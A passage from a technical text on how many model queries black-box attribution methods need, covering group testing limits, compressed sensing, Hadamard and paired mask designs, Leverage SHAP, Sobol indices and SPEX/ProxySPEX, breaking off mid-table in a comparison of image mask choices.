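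The experimenter can also reuse the model's outputs from a coin-toss sample to estimate average effects and interactions between pairs of parts, and to test how well the scores predict the output on unseen masks. But such a sample gives poor estimates of Shapley values. With 50 parts, about 97% of coin-toss masks keep between 18 and 32 of them, but masks in this range have only 14% of the total weight in KernelSHAP's regression. A reweighted estimate would depend heavily on the few masks outside this range.

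Error bars are easy to calculate when the masks are independent. For a difference in means, the experimenter divides the variance of the answers in each group by the number of masks in the group, adds the two results and takes the square root. This requires no further queries, and the result can be used to estimate roughly how many more masks a given precision would require. The experimenter still has to allow for the number of parts. If each of the 50 regions has a 95% interval, about two of the 45 irrelevant ones will appear to have an effect by chance, however many masks are drawn. Counting only effects larger than 3.3 standard errors keeps the chance of any such false alarm below about 5%. The usual formulas for error bars do not apply to Lasso, because it uses the same answers to decide which scores are zero and to estimate the rest. The experimenter can instead use half of the masks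 to select the parts and the other half to measure their effects.

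## The fewest queries that can identify the important parts

Random masking can take thousands of queries. Better-chosen masks could reduce that number, but not below the minimum that any method needs. A counting argument gives a lower limit on this minimum for the simplest task, identifying the $k$ relevant parts among $d$ without measuring the size of their effects.

### Counting the possible sets

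There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ parts from $d$. If the model answers every query with yes or no, $T$ queries can produce at most $2^T$ different sequences of answers. Two sets that produce the same sequence are indistinguishable, so an experimenter who wants to be certain needs $2^T \ge \binom{d}{k}$, or

$$T \ge \log_2 \binom{d}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits it takes to name the set. A yes/no answer supplies at most one bit.

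Suppose a language model answers a question from a document of 1,000 sentences, five of which are decisive, and it gives its original answer only if all five are visible. Hiding a group of sentences therefore changes the answer exactly when the group contains at least one of the five. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five sentences from 1,000, and the base-two logarithm of this number is 42.9, so no method can be certain to find all five with fewer than 43 queries.

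Accepting some risk of error barely lowers this limit. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, give $2^T/\binom{d}{k}$ as an upper bound on the probability of naming the right set, whether or not the masks depend on earlier answers. The bound is 13% with 40 queries and 0.1% with 33.

Finding the five sentences is an example of group testing, a problem that arose in the 1940s when the US army screened recruits for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many soldiers, because one negative result clears the whole group. Later researchers improved on his scheme with repeated halving, which works as follows for the document:

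1. Hide every sentence that is not yet known to be decisive. If the answer stays the same, stop.
2. Otherwise, hide half of those sentences. If the answer changes, this half contains a decisive sentence; if not, the other half does.
3. Keep halving the group that must contain a decisive sentence until only one sentence is left. Leave it visible from then on and return to step 1.

Finding each decisive sentence takes one check and at most ten halvings, and a last check confirms that none remain, so finding all five takes at most 56 queries. Starting with five groups of 200 sentences reduces the maximum to 50. Removing one sentence at a time also finds all five, since none is redundant, but takes 1,000 queries.

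### Random groups

Repeated halving is slow because most queries can't be chosen until the previous answer arrives. Random masks can all be chosen in advance, and they need few extra queries when relevant parts are rare. Aldridge and colleagues report that random tests, in which each item is included in each test independently, approach the maximum of one bit of information per test as problems grow very large, provided that $k$ grows more slowly than the cube root of $d$. Five relevant sentences out of 1,000 are within this range, since the cube root of 1,000 is 10.

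The actual number is higher for a document of 1,000 sentences, because that is not a very large problem. Suppose the experimenter hides each sentence with probability 13%, which makes the answer change in half of the queries. A rival set that differs from the true set by a single sentence would give the same answer as the true set to a random query with probability $2^{-1/5}$, or 87%. Adding up the chances for all rival sets puts the probability that any of them still fits every answer below 5% after 84 queries. That is about twice the counting bound and one and a half times the number of queries that halving needs.

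Finding the one set that fits could mean checking trillions of candidates. It is much easier to cross out every sentence that was hidden in any query that didn't change the answer. If each query hides each sentence with probability 1/6, this rule leaves exactly the five decisive sentences after 143 queries, again with at least 95% probability. There are better shortcuts than this rule. In a simulation with 500 items, ten of them relevant, Aldridge and colleagues found that two fast algorithms succeeded almost as often as an exhaustive search.

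The probability of hiding a part matters much more here than it did for an additive model. If each sentence is hidden with probability 1/2, as in ContextCite, then on average 31 out of 32 queries hide at least one of the five. The answer almost always changes, so each query gives only 0.2 bits of information, and identifying all five takes at least about 214 queries. If any one of the five sentences were enough to preserve the answer, the best masks would keep only 13% of the sentences. The experimenter usually doesn't know in advance which case applies.

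| Method, for 5 decisive sentences among 1,000 | Queries | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | at least 43 | any number |
| Repeated halving, starting from five groups | at most 50 | many |
| Repeated halving, starting from the whole document | at most 56 | many |
| Random masks that hide 13%, exhaustive search for the set | 84, for 95% success | one |
| Dorfman's scheme: about 71 groups, then each member of the groups that changed the answer | about 141 | two |
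| Random masks that hide 1/6, crossing out | 143, for 95% success | one |
| Random masks that hide half | at least about 214 | one |
| One sentence at a time | 1,000 | one |

Random masks become less efficient than adaptive ones as relevant parts become more common. Aldridge and colleagues show that masks planned without seeing any answers can supply one bit per query only while $k$ is below about $d^{0.41}$. If $k$ grows like $d^{0.75}$, the best such masks supply 0.23 bits per query, so they need more than four times as many queries as adaptive masks, which still supply one bit. When more than about 37% of the parts are relevant, even adaptive masks cannot guarantee an improvement on testing every part separately.

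### Numerical answers and compressed sensing

Most attribution methods record a number, which can supply more than one bit per query. If each of the five sentences adds 0.2 to a noiseless output, the output has six possible values and supplies at most $\log_2 6 = 2.6$ bits, so the limit falls from 43 queries to 17. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) points out that, without noise, $2k$ suitably weighted sums are enough to determine effects of any size, however many parts there are in total. With noise, the number of queries needed again depends on the number of parts.

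Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few noisy weighted sums. Its central result resembles the theorem behind ContextCite: random weights, followed by Lasso or a similar method, recover the list from a number of sums of order

$$k \log(d/k).$$

"Of order" leaves out a constant factor, so the formula shows how the number of queries grows but does not give a budget. It also assumes that the output is a sum of separate effects, all but $k$ of which are zero. Arias-Castro and colleagues further assume independent Gaussian noise of constant variance and weights drawn from a random projection, which can be positive or negative. Coin-toss masks behave similarly once the regression includes a constant term, because this amounts to replacing the zeros and ones with $-1/2$ and $+1/2$.

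The effects must also be large enough to stand out from the noise. Malloy and Nowak (2013), in *Near-Optimal Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, give the condition for naming the exact set with weights fixed in advance. For coin-toss masks it becomes

$$T > c\,\frac{4s^2 \ln d}{a_{\min}^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $a_{\min}$ the smallest non-zero effect and $c$ a constant. With 1,000 parts and $s=0.05$, the right-hand side is $1.7c$ if the smallest effect is 0.2 and $173c$ if it is 0.02. For strong effects, then, the number of queries depends mainly on how many sets are possible, and for weak effects it depends on the noise.

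### The query as a noisy channel

Karakaya and Ercetin combine both limits by treating each query as one use of a communication channel. The true explanation is the message, the mask is the input, the model's answer is the output, and the attribution method is the decoder. Naming the relevant set takes $H(S)=\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. The capacity $C$ is the most information that an average query can supply about $\Phi$, the list of all effects, under any distribution of masks. If the model is additive and the effects and the noise are Gaussian, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a query with mask $z$ supplies

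$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z^{\top}\Phi)}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

Karakaya and Ercetin's main theorem is a strong converse. If $H(S)/T$ exceeds the capacity $C$, the probability of naming the wrong set is at least $1-e^{-AT}$ for some positive constant $A$, so failure is nearly certain when $T$ is large. They state this for every decoder and for both adaptive and random masks. They also argue that below capacity, an exhaustive search succeeds with probability approaching one.

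A simulation tested the theory on a model with 12 parts, two of them relevant. The two effects were drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes 6.04 bits. Three decoders received the same masks and answers: an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs, Lasso, and ordinary least squares followed by picking the two largest scores. The exhaustive search went from failing to succeeding at about the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6.04 bits. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. For some numbers of queries, the answers were enough to identify the pair, but the regressions behind LIME and KernelSHAP still often failed.

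### Weak points in the channel argument

The capacity counts information about the sizes of the effects as well as information about which parts have them. In the 12-part simulation, the query that hides nothing supplies the most information by this measure. It supplies 3.83 bits, but they are all about the sum of the two effects and not about which parts are responsible, because every pair produces the same distribution of answers. Repeating this query 22 times would supply more than the required 6.04 bits without identifying either part. Reaching the threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient for identifying the important parts.

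Random masks avoid this extreme, but no decoder can distinguish a relevant part from an irrelevant one if both are visible in exactly the same queries. If the experimenter keeps each of the 12 parts with probability 1/2, the chance that every relevant part has a unique pattern of visibility is 25% after four queries and 92% after eight. Two queries can never separate 12 parts because they allow only four patterns, even though two queries at 3.83 bits each would exceed the threshold.

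The proof for adaptive masks also has a gap. Karakaya and Ercetin calculate the capacity as though the effects were independent of the mask, but an adaptive mask depends on earlier answers, which depend on the effects. Arias-Castro and colleagues identify this dependence as the main obstacle to standard information bounds for adaptive measurements and use a different kind of proof to avoid it. The converse may still be true despite the gap. For yes/no answers, the counting bound covers adaptive masks without assuming independence.

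Karakaya and Ercetin also model interactions between parts, which they call curvature, as Gaussian noise. They describe the result as a worst-case lower bound on capacity. Because the true capacity might be higher, proving that recovery is impossible requires an upper bound. In a deterministic model, repeating a mask gives the same departures from additivity, and a decoder that includes interactions can predict them, as methods based on sparse Fourier masks do.

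Their own experiment shows how much interactions can increase the errors of a decoder that ignores them. They used fewer queries than parts and added either random noise or a fixed pattern of pairwise interactions to an additive model. As the noise became weaker, the error rates of Lasso and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large scores) fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, with Lasso improving first. With interactions instead of noise, both error rates levelled off above zero. This is good evidence against using an additive decoder for such a model, but it is not good evidence that every decoder would fail.

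### How many regions an image can have

Karakaya and Ercetin also apply the theory to the number of regions an image is cut into. They used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple artificial model that sums the brightness of the face's pixels and adds noise, so the relevant area was known. With the budget fixed at 300 queries, they cut the photograph into more and more regions, estimated the scores by ridge regression, and measured their correlation with the true map. The correlation was high while the number of regions stayed well below 150. It fell rapidly as the number approached 150 and then 300, eventually to nearly zero.

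These limits, half the number of queries and the full number, are what one would expect from regression with too few equations, and do not come directly from the counting bound. If the face covers a tenth of the picture, then 30 of 300 regions are relevant and naming them takes 137 bits, or less than half a bit per query. A decoder that exploits sparsity might therefore do better. A second test on the same photograph used Lasso, and the correlation stayed high until naming the regions took more bits than the queries were estimated to provide. This is closer to a test of the theory, although the estimate again includes information about effect sizes.

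How quickly the limit tightens as the experimenter cuts the face more finely depends on whether $k$, the number of relevant regions, stays fixed. Karakaya and Ercetin's formula keeps $k$ constant, but finer cuts also increase it. If a tenth of the regions are always relevant, each region adds about 0.47 bits to the message. At one bit per query, 300 queries could then identify the relevant regions among at most about 650. If only five regions were relevant at every level of detail, 300 queries would be enough for more regions than any image has pixels.

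Scoring every part takes far more information than naming a few. Naming five parts out of 50 takes 21 bits, while placing each of the 50 scores in one of 20 intervals takes 216. Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $d$ when every part can have a different score, as in KernelSHAP. Sparse explanations need fewer queries than complete ones in large part because the user requests less detail.

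### What theory says about adaptive masks

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that, for noisy weighted sums, choosing each query based on earlier answers does not in general do much better than planning every query in advance, contrary to what they call a "folk theorem". With weights fixed in advance, the mean squared error for the hardest sparse lists is at least a constant times $\frac{k}{T}\log(d/k)\,\sigma^2$. No adaptive method can bring it below $\frac{1}{33}\frac{k}{T}\sigma^2$, so adaptivity can remove at most the logarithm, apart from constants. Using half the budget to find the relevant entries and the other half to measure them does not reduce the error by a further factor of $k/d$ when the effects are so weak that finding them exhausts the budget.

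The proof also gives a limit for masks. Arias-Castro and colleagues restrict the squared weights in each measurement to a total of 1. If one instead allows weights of 0 or 1 for every part, the same steps show that, when each part is relevant with probability $k/d$ and every relevant part has effect $\mu$, the expected number of misclassified parts is at least

$$k\left(1-\frac{\mu\sqrt{T}}{2s}\right).$$

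With 100 queries, noise of 0.05 and effects of 0.005, any method makes, on average, at least half as many errors as there are relevant parts, however it chooses its masks.

Choosing queries adaptively can help greatly once the effects are strong enough to locate. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated a list of 512 numbers with one non-zero entry and allowed 128 measurements, half to locate the entry and half to estimate it. When the entry was small, the adaptive methods had about the same error as random measurements. Above a threshold size, their error fell rapidly to the level achievable with the second half of the measurements if the location were already known.

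Adaptive measurements can also find a range of fairly weak effects that measurements fixed in advance cannot. Malloy and Nowak measure strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with the square of the smallest effect. Fixed measurements need a ratio proportional to $\log d$, while adaptive ones need only $\log k$. For five relevant parts among 1,000, the two logarithms differ by a factor of 4.3, so adaptive measurements could find effects about half as large if the constants were equal. *On the Fundamental Limits of Recovering Tree Sparse Vectors* (2013) likewise puts the best possible improvement in effect size at a constant times $\sqrt{\log k/\log d}$, so the gain is larger when relevant parts are rarer.

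Malloy and Nowak's method measures the sums of several groups, keeps the most promising groups and splits them in half, using more of its measuring power at later steps. It improves sensitivity without changing how the number of measurements grows, and needs $2k\log_2(d/k)$ measurements, or about 76 to find five parts among 1,000. Its guarantee of finding the exact set generally requires all effects to have the same sign, because opposite effects in one group can cancel out.

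Most of this gain doesn't carry over to masks. The gain comes from concentrating a limited measurement budget, such as energy or time, on a few entries. A mask can only hide a part or keep it, and the part's effect doesn't grow when the experimenter tests fewer parts at once. In an additive model with constant noise variance $s^2$, regression on $N$ coin-toss masks estimates each effect with a variance of about $4s^2/N$ if $N$ is much larger than the number of parts $d$. Spending all $N$ queries on a single part, half with it and half without, gives the same variance for that part and no information about the others. Concentrating queries helps more when the apparent noise comes from interactions, because holding the other parts fixed removes it. The experimenter then measures the part's effect in one context instead of its average effect.

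Two other results are more favourable to adaptivity. *Improved Algorithms for Adaptive Compressed Sensing* (2018) describes a method by Indyk, Price and Woodruff that, for a fixed accuracy, approximates a list with order $k\log\log d$ measurements, where non-adaptive methods need order $k\log(d/k)$. The method measures arbitrary weighted sums, so this count does not directly give a query budget for masks. *Adaptive Compressed Sensing for Support Recovery of Structured Sparse Sets* (2014) finds significant gains from adaptivity when the relevant entries form known kinds of pattern. These gains could matter for images, where important regions are often adjacent.

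### When random masks are close to the limit

Random masks leave little room for improvement when few parts matter, the effects of those parts roughly add up and are well above the noise, and the decoder exploits sparsity. ContextCite's example of 32 masks for 98 sentences is probably such a case. If five sentences mattered, identifying them would take 26 bits, so a method using yes/no answers could save at most six queries. RISE is much further from this limit. Identifying five of its 49 grid cells takes 21 bits, but it uses at least 4,000 queries, partly because it produces a full map instead of a short list and partly because it averages the answers.

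Targeting can save far more queries when an output depends on many parts together. Suppose the model gives its original answer only if ten specific sentences out of 1,000 are all visible. If a coin toss decides whether each sentence is visible, all ten are visible in only one of every 1,024 queries on average, so nearly every query returns the same uninformative answer. Repeated halving starts from the original document, where all ten are visible, and finds them in at most 111 queries.

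## Planning the masks in advance

An experimenter can plan every mask before the first query. The queries can still run in parallel, as with random masks, but the experimenter chooses which combinations of parts to test. The simplest plan is leave-one-out, which hides one part at a time.

### Hiding one part at a time

Whether leave-one-out works better than random masking depends on how the parts of the input combine to affect the output. Suppose a language model answers a question from a document, and either of two sentences contains enough information to answer it. Hiding one sentence leaves the other visible, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Random masking that hides each sentence with probability 0.5 hides the second sentence in half of the masks, and in those masks the model can answer only if the first is visible. The same is true with the sentences swapped, so random masking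 gives each a score of 0.5.

Now suppose the model fails if any one of six sentences is missing. Leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. Under coin-toss masks, a sentence makes a difference only if the other five are visible, so its average effect is 1/32. Only one mask in 64 keeps all six. The experimenter needs nearly 700 random masks before an effect of 1/32 exceeds 3.3 standard errors. In a 50-sentence document, leave-one-out finds all six with 51 queries.

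Fel, Cadène and colleagues tested both approaches on text and photographs in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. For text, they explained 1,000 film-review sentences, deleted up to 20 words from each in order of score, and tracked the classifier's prediction (lower is better). Leave-one-out did best of seven methods, with 0.531 on the transformer BERT and 0.440 on an older recurrent network. Their own method, whose masks delete half the words on average, got 0.662 and 0.523. When they changed its masks to delete about one word in twenty, the result on BERT improved to 0.527. Most of the gap on BERT therefore came from how much text each mask removed.

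On photographs, leave-one-out did far worse, with a deletion area of 0.350 on the image classifier ResNet50V2, against 0.127 for RISE. One reason is that hiding a single patch of a dog leaves most of the dog in view. But 0.350 is also worse than the 0.235 that Fel and colleagues got by deleting pixels in random order, which suggests that something else contributed. Deleting scattered pixels probably spoils a picture faster than deleting one region after another. Fel and colleagues also describe the leave-one-out score as the prediction that remains when a region is hidden, which would rank the least important regions first. If they did rank them this way, the result is not evidence against leave-one-out.

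### Changing many parts at once

Leave-one-out is inefficient when outputs are noisy, whether because the replacement values are random or because the model's output varies between runs. With 50 parts, the experimenter runs 51 queries but uses only two of them for each score. The score is the difference between those two outputs, so if each output has variance $s^2$, the score has variance $2s^2$.

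It is more efficient to change many parts in every query, so that each answer counts towards every score. With three parts A, B and C, four masks are enough: one keeps everything, and the others keep only A, only B and only C. The estimated effect of A is

$$\hat a_A = \frac{v(ABC)+v(A)}{2} - \frac{v(B)+v(C)}{2}.$$

B and C are each visible once on each side of the minus sign, so in an additive model their effects cancel exactly. The variance is $s^2/2 + s^2/2 = s^2$, half that of leave-one-out, which also takes four queries.

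Larger designs of this kind come from Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of $+1$ and $-1$ in which any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. One can build them by starting from a table with the single entry 1 and repeatedly doubling it:

$$H \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} H & H \\ H & -H \end{pmatrix}.$$

Six doublings give 64 rows and 64 columns, and each row becomes a mask. The first column is constant, so the experimenter assigns the 50 parts to 50 of the other 63 columns and keeps a part where its column has $+1$. Each part is then visible in 32 masks and hidden in 32, and every other part is visible in 16 masks of each group. The variance of an effect is $s^2/32 + s^2/32 = s^2/16$. To match this by repeating its queries, leave-one-out would need about 1,040 of them, even with the best division between the original input and the inputs with a hidden part.

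Random masks also change many parts at once, and they come close to this precision if the budget is large enough.

| Design for 50 parts, additive model | Queries | Variance of each effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51 | $2s^2$ |
| Coin-toss masks with regression | 64 | about $0.31s^2$ |
| Hadamard design | 64 | $0.0625s^2$ |
| Coin-toss masks with regression | 1,024 | about $0.0041s^2$ |
| Hadamard design | 1,024 | $0.0039s^2$ |

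With 64 queries, perfect balance cuts the variance to a fifth of what random masks give. With 1,024 queries, it cuts the variance by only 5%, because a large random sample is already nearly balanced.

The exact cancellation depends on the parts not interacting. Suppose that in the three-part example the model outputs 1 only if A and B are both visible. The mask that keeps everything then returns 1 and the other three return 0. All three parts get a score of 1/2, although the model ignores C. Across the four masks, the joint effect of A and B follows the same pattern as an effect of C would, so repeating the design doesn't help. Freshly drawn random masks would turn this interaction into noise that shrinks as the sample grows. The 64-mask design can fail completely in the example with the six necessary sentences. If the original document is the only mask that keeps all six, all 50 sentences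 get the same score of 1/32.

Adding the complement of every mask, which swaps the hidden and kept parts, removes part of this problem. In the three-part example, the four complements complete the set of eight possible masks, and the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the correct average effects. In larger designs, adding complements doubles the number of queries and stops interactions between two parts from distorting the scores, but interactions among three parts can still distort them.

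### Paired masks and Leverage SHAP

Complements are especially useful for Shapley values. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|-1}}\left(v(S) - v(\bar S)\right),$$

where $\bar S$ is the complement of $S$. A Shapley value is thus a weighted average of differences between a mask and its complement. Anything that raises both answers equally has no influence on it, but adds error if the experimenter queries $S$ without $\bar S$. Paired sampling avoids this error by drawing a mask at random and always querying its complement too. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that pairing reduced the error of their own method by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tested.

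That method, Leverage SHAP, also changes how often masks of each size appear. It uses leverage scores, which measure how strongly a single data point can pull a fitted regression. Musco and Witter proved that in the regression behind KernelSHAP, a mask that keeps $|z|$ of the $d$ parts has the leverage score

$$\ell_z = \binom{d}{|z|}^{-1}.$$

The scores of all masks of each size therefore sum to 1. To draw masks in proportion to their scores, the experimenter picks a size from 1 to $d-1$ uniformly at random, then a random subset of that size. With 50 parts, 4% of these masks keep a single part or all but one, compared with 23% under KernelSHAP's distribution.

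Ribeiro and colleagues drew the masks for LIME in much the same way as Leverage SHAP does, but the two methods weight them differently. Leverage SHAP divides KernelSHAP's weight for each mask by the chance of drawing that mask, so it still estimates Shapley values. It also never draws the same mask twice.

Musco and Witter guarantee that a number of queries of order

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

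is enough, with probability $1-\delta$, for the regression's squared error over all possible masks to be at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest achievable. It follows that

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where $\hat\phi$ lists the estimated Shapley values, $\phi$ the true ones, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of unexplained to explained variation in the Shapley regression. In an additive model $\gamma$ is zero and the estimates are exact. Strong interactions make $\gamma$ large and the bound weak. As with the limits for sparse recovery, the constants are unstated. Musco and Witter note that other researchers have since proved comparable guarantees for KernelSHAP.

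They measured the error directly on boosted decision trees, for which a fast algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values. They trained the trees on eight tabular datasets and ran each method 100 times with ten queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the true values.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
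|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 0.047 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The eighth dataset, Iris, has so few features that the budget covered every possible mask, and both improved methods were practically exact. The version of KernelSHAP in the SHAP library already pairs its masks and limits repetition. On Communities, pairing and limiting repetition reduced the error fivefold, and Leverage SHAP reduced it by a further 40%. The remaining error is about 12% of the size of the true values, down from 34% for basic KernelSHAP.

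The guarantee doesn't cover the version that Musco and Witter tested, which fixes the number of masks of each size instead of choosing it at random, though they believe it still holds. The trees were also at most four levels deep, so no single tree could combine more than four features. Neural networks may have stronger interactions between features.

### Quasi-random masks and Sobol indices

Independent random draws leave gaps and clusters. Quasi-random sequences are fixed lists of points that cover the space of possible masks more evenly. Fel and colleagues use one to estimate Sobol indices, which come from the study of how uncertain inputs affect engineering and physical models. Their masks contain numbers between 0 and 1, so a mask can dim a region instead of hiding it. The total Sobol index of a part is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other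 part were fixed:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_i\left(v \mid \text{all other parts}\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}.$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take two sets of $N$ masks, A and B, from a quasi-random sequence.
2. For each part, make a copy of set A in which that part's values come from B.
3. Query all the masks, which takes $N(d+2)$ queries.
4. For each part, average the squared differences between the answers for A and for its altered copy, and divide by twice the variance of the answers for A.

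Estimating the total Sobol index amounts to changing one part at a time from $N$ starting points. Squaring the differences in output keeps effects of opposite sign from cancelling. In the exclusive-or example, where averaging over contexts gives both parts a score of zero, each has a total Sobol index of 1. The index does not show whether a part raises or lowers the output, so Fel and colleagues offer a version that takes its sign from leave-one-out.

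The Sobol method divided each image into an 11-by-11 grid and, with $N=32$, used 3,936 queries, compared with 8,000 for RISE. On 2,000 photographs, it had a smaller deletion area than RISE on all four networks, for example 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2 and 0.104 against 0.119 on EfficientNet. It also pointed to the right object more often. With only 492 queries, however, its deletion area on ResNet50V2 rose to 0.151, which was worse than that of RISE with 8,000.

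In another test, Fel and colleagues gave both methods a 7-by-7 grid and compared each method's rankings with its own ranking after 10,000 queries. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol method and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.73, respectively.

These results show that the Sobol method is more efficient than the original RISE, but not how much quasi-random masks contribute. The two methods also estimate different quantities and calculate them differently, and RISE's divisor adds avoidable noise. Thirty-two starting points can spread the values of each of the 121 parts evenly, but they are too few to cover most combinations of parts. Each altered copy also contributes to only one score, so the procedure loses the main advantage of changing many parts at once.

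### Coded masks for finding interactions

Most of these designs return one score for each part and treat interactions between parts as a nuisance. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together, which a separate score for each word cannot express. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses masks designed to find such interactions in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts.

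They write the model's output as a Fourier transform, a sum with one term for every set $T$ of parts:

$$v(z) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} z_i}.$$

A term changes sign whenever the experimenter hides or restores one part of its set. For a set with a single part, the coefficient $F$ is the part's average effect under coin-toss masks, divided by $-2$. For larger sets, the coefficients describe interactions. With 100 parts there are about 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few have large coefficients, and finds them in these steps:

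1. Draw eight masks by coin toss and combine them in all $2^8 = 256$ ways. The Fourier transform of the 256 answers has 256 bins. Each bin holds the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that these masks cannot tell apart.
2. Repeat the 256 queries with a fixed group of parts switched in every mask, from visible to hidden or the reverse. This flips the sign of a coefficient if the group contains an odd number of parts from its set. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, its signs over many such repetitions identify the parts in its set.
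3. Choose the groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communication, so that the decoder can still identify the set if smaller coefficients corrupt some of the signs.
4. Do all this for three independent draws of the eight masks. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it, which may leave a single large coefficient in one of them, and continue until nothing new appears.

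The number of queries is about $3 \times 2^8 \times 5\log_2 d$, where the 5 sets the combined number of parts and sign errors the code can handle. For 100 parts, this is roughly 25,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 20,000. The plan is still partly random, because the eight masks in the first step come from coin tosses.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two collections of questions about texts, HotpotQA and DROP. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX explanations predicted the output up to 20% better than those from methods that score parts separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the largest three-sentence interaction was between the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge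 that SPEX can fail if the large coefficients are not sparse, and that it may need too many queries for expensive models.

### Random masks with a better decoder

ProxySPEX, from an overlapping group of researchers, abandons the coded masks. It has four steps:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and query the model.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the answers. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
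3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, which takes no further queries, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
4. Refit these coefficients to the original answers if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The trees work well because interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that if a set of parts has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When they removed one part from each large interaction, on average more than 80% of the remaining sets also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees grow one split at a time, so they find an interaction easily if some of its parts have an effect without the others.

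The tests covered four datasets, with budgets of 2, 4, 6 or 8 times $d\log_2 d$ queries. The last column gives the range from the smallest budget for the shortest input to the largest budget for the longest input.

| Dataset | Parts per input | Model | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 to 512 words | DistilBERT | 4,096 to 36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 64 to 128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | 768 to 7,168 |
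| DROP | 256 to 512 words | Llama-3-8B | 4,096 to 36,864 |
| MS-COCO captioned images | 60 to 85 image patches and words | CLIP | about 710 to 4,360 |

The baseline was Lasso with one score per part. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs on 1,000 unseen masks about 15% to 25% better than Lasso on average, and kept improving with larger budgets after Lasso had levelled off. SPEX became competitive with Lasso only at the larger budgets. Butler and colleagues also removed the parts that each method identified as most influential. Removing the parts identified by ProxySPEX changed the output more than removing those identified by Lasso on all four datasets. For SPEX, this was true only on the film reviews.

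ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Butler and colleagues plot this reduction for film reviews and captioned images. The whole calculation was only about three times as fast on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

A better decoder can therefore outweigh a better mask design. ProxySPEX uses uniform random masks, the simplest kind, but its decoder exploits hierarchy as well as sparsity, whereas SPEX plans its masks carefully and decodes using sparsity alone. Because the two methods differ in both masks and decoder, the comparison doesn't show that random masks are better than coded ones. Fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs on SPEX's masks would be a fairer test of the mask design. The comparison with Lasso comes closer to isolating the decoder's effect, since Lasso also works well with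 uniform random masks.

Both papers measure faithfulness on masks that keep each part with probability 1/2, which gives methods that learn from such masks an advantage over Shapley values. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP had a negative R-squared in the earlier SPEX tests, meaning that its predictions were worse than always predicting the average output.

Boosted trees did worse in simulations with sparse interactions that were not hierarchical. The exclusive-or function is the smallest example, since neither input predicts the output alone and splitting on either one first does not improve the tree's fit. SPEX's decoder does not depend on such lower-order effects to find an interaction.

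### How much the choice of masks matters for images

Most studies compare complete methods, so they can't show whether the masks, the calculation or the way the image was divided into parts caused a difference in results. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) instead tested over 300 combinations of these components. It used 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, and required nearly a billion model runs.

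The comparison covered four ways of choosing masks for an image with about 49 regions. "Only one" hides a single region at a time (leave-one-out), and "all but one" keeps a single region at a time. Random sampling hides each region with probability 1/2. "Entropic" sampling resembles KernelSHAP's default behaviour. It goes through the masks in a fixed order, starting with those that hide nothing or everything, then those that hide or keep only one region, then two, and so on.

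An explanation's quality score is the average prediction as pixels are hidden from least to most influential, minus the average as they are hidden in the opposite order. The score is in percentage points, and higher is better.

| Masks | Queries | Averaging, as in RISE | Regression, as in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
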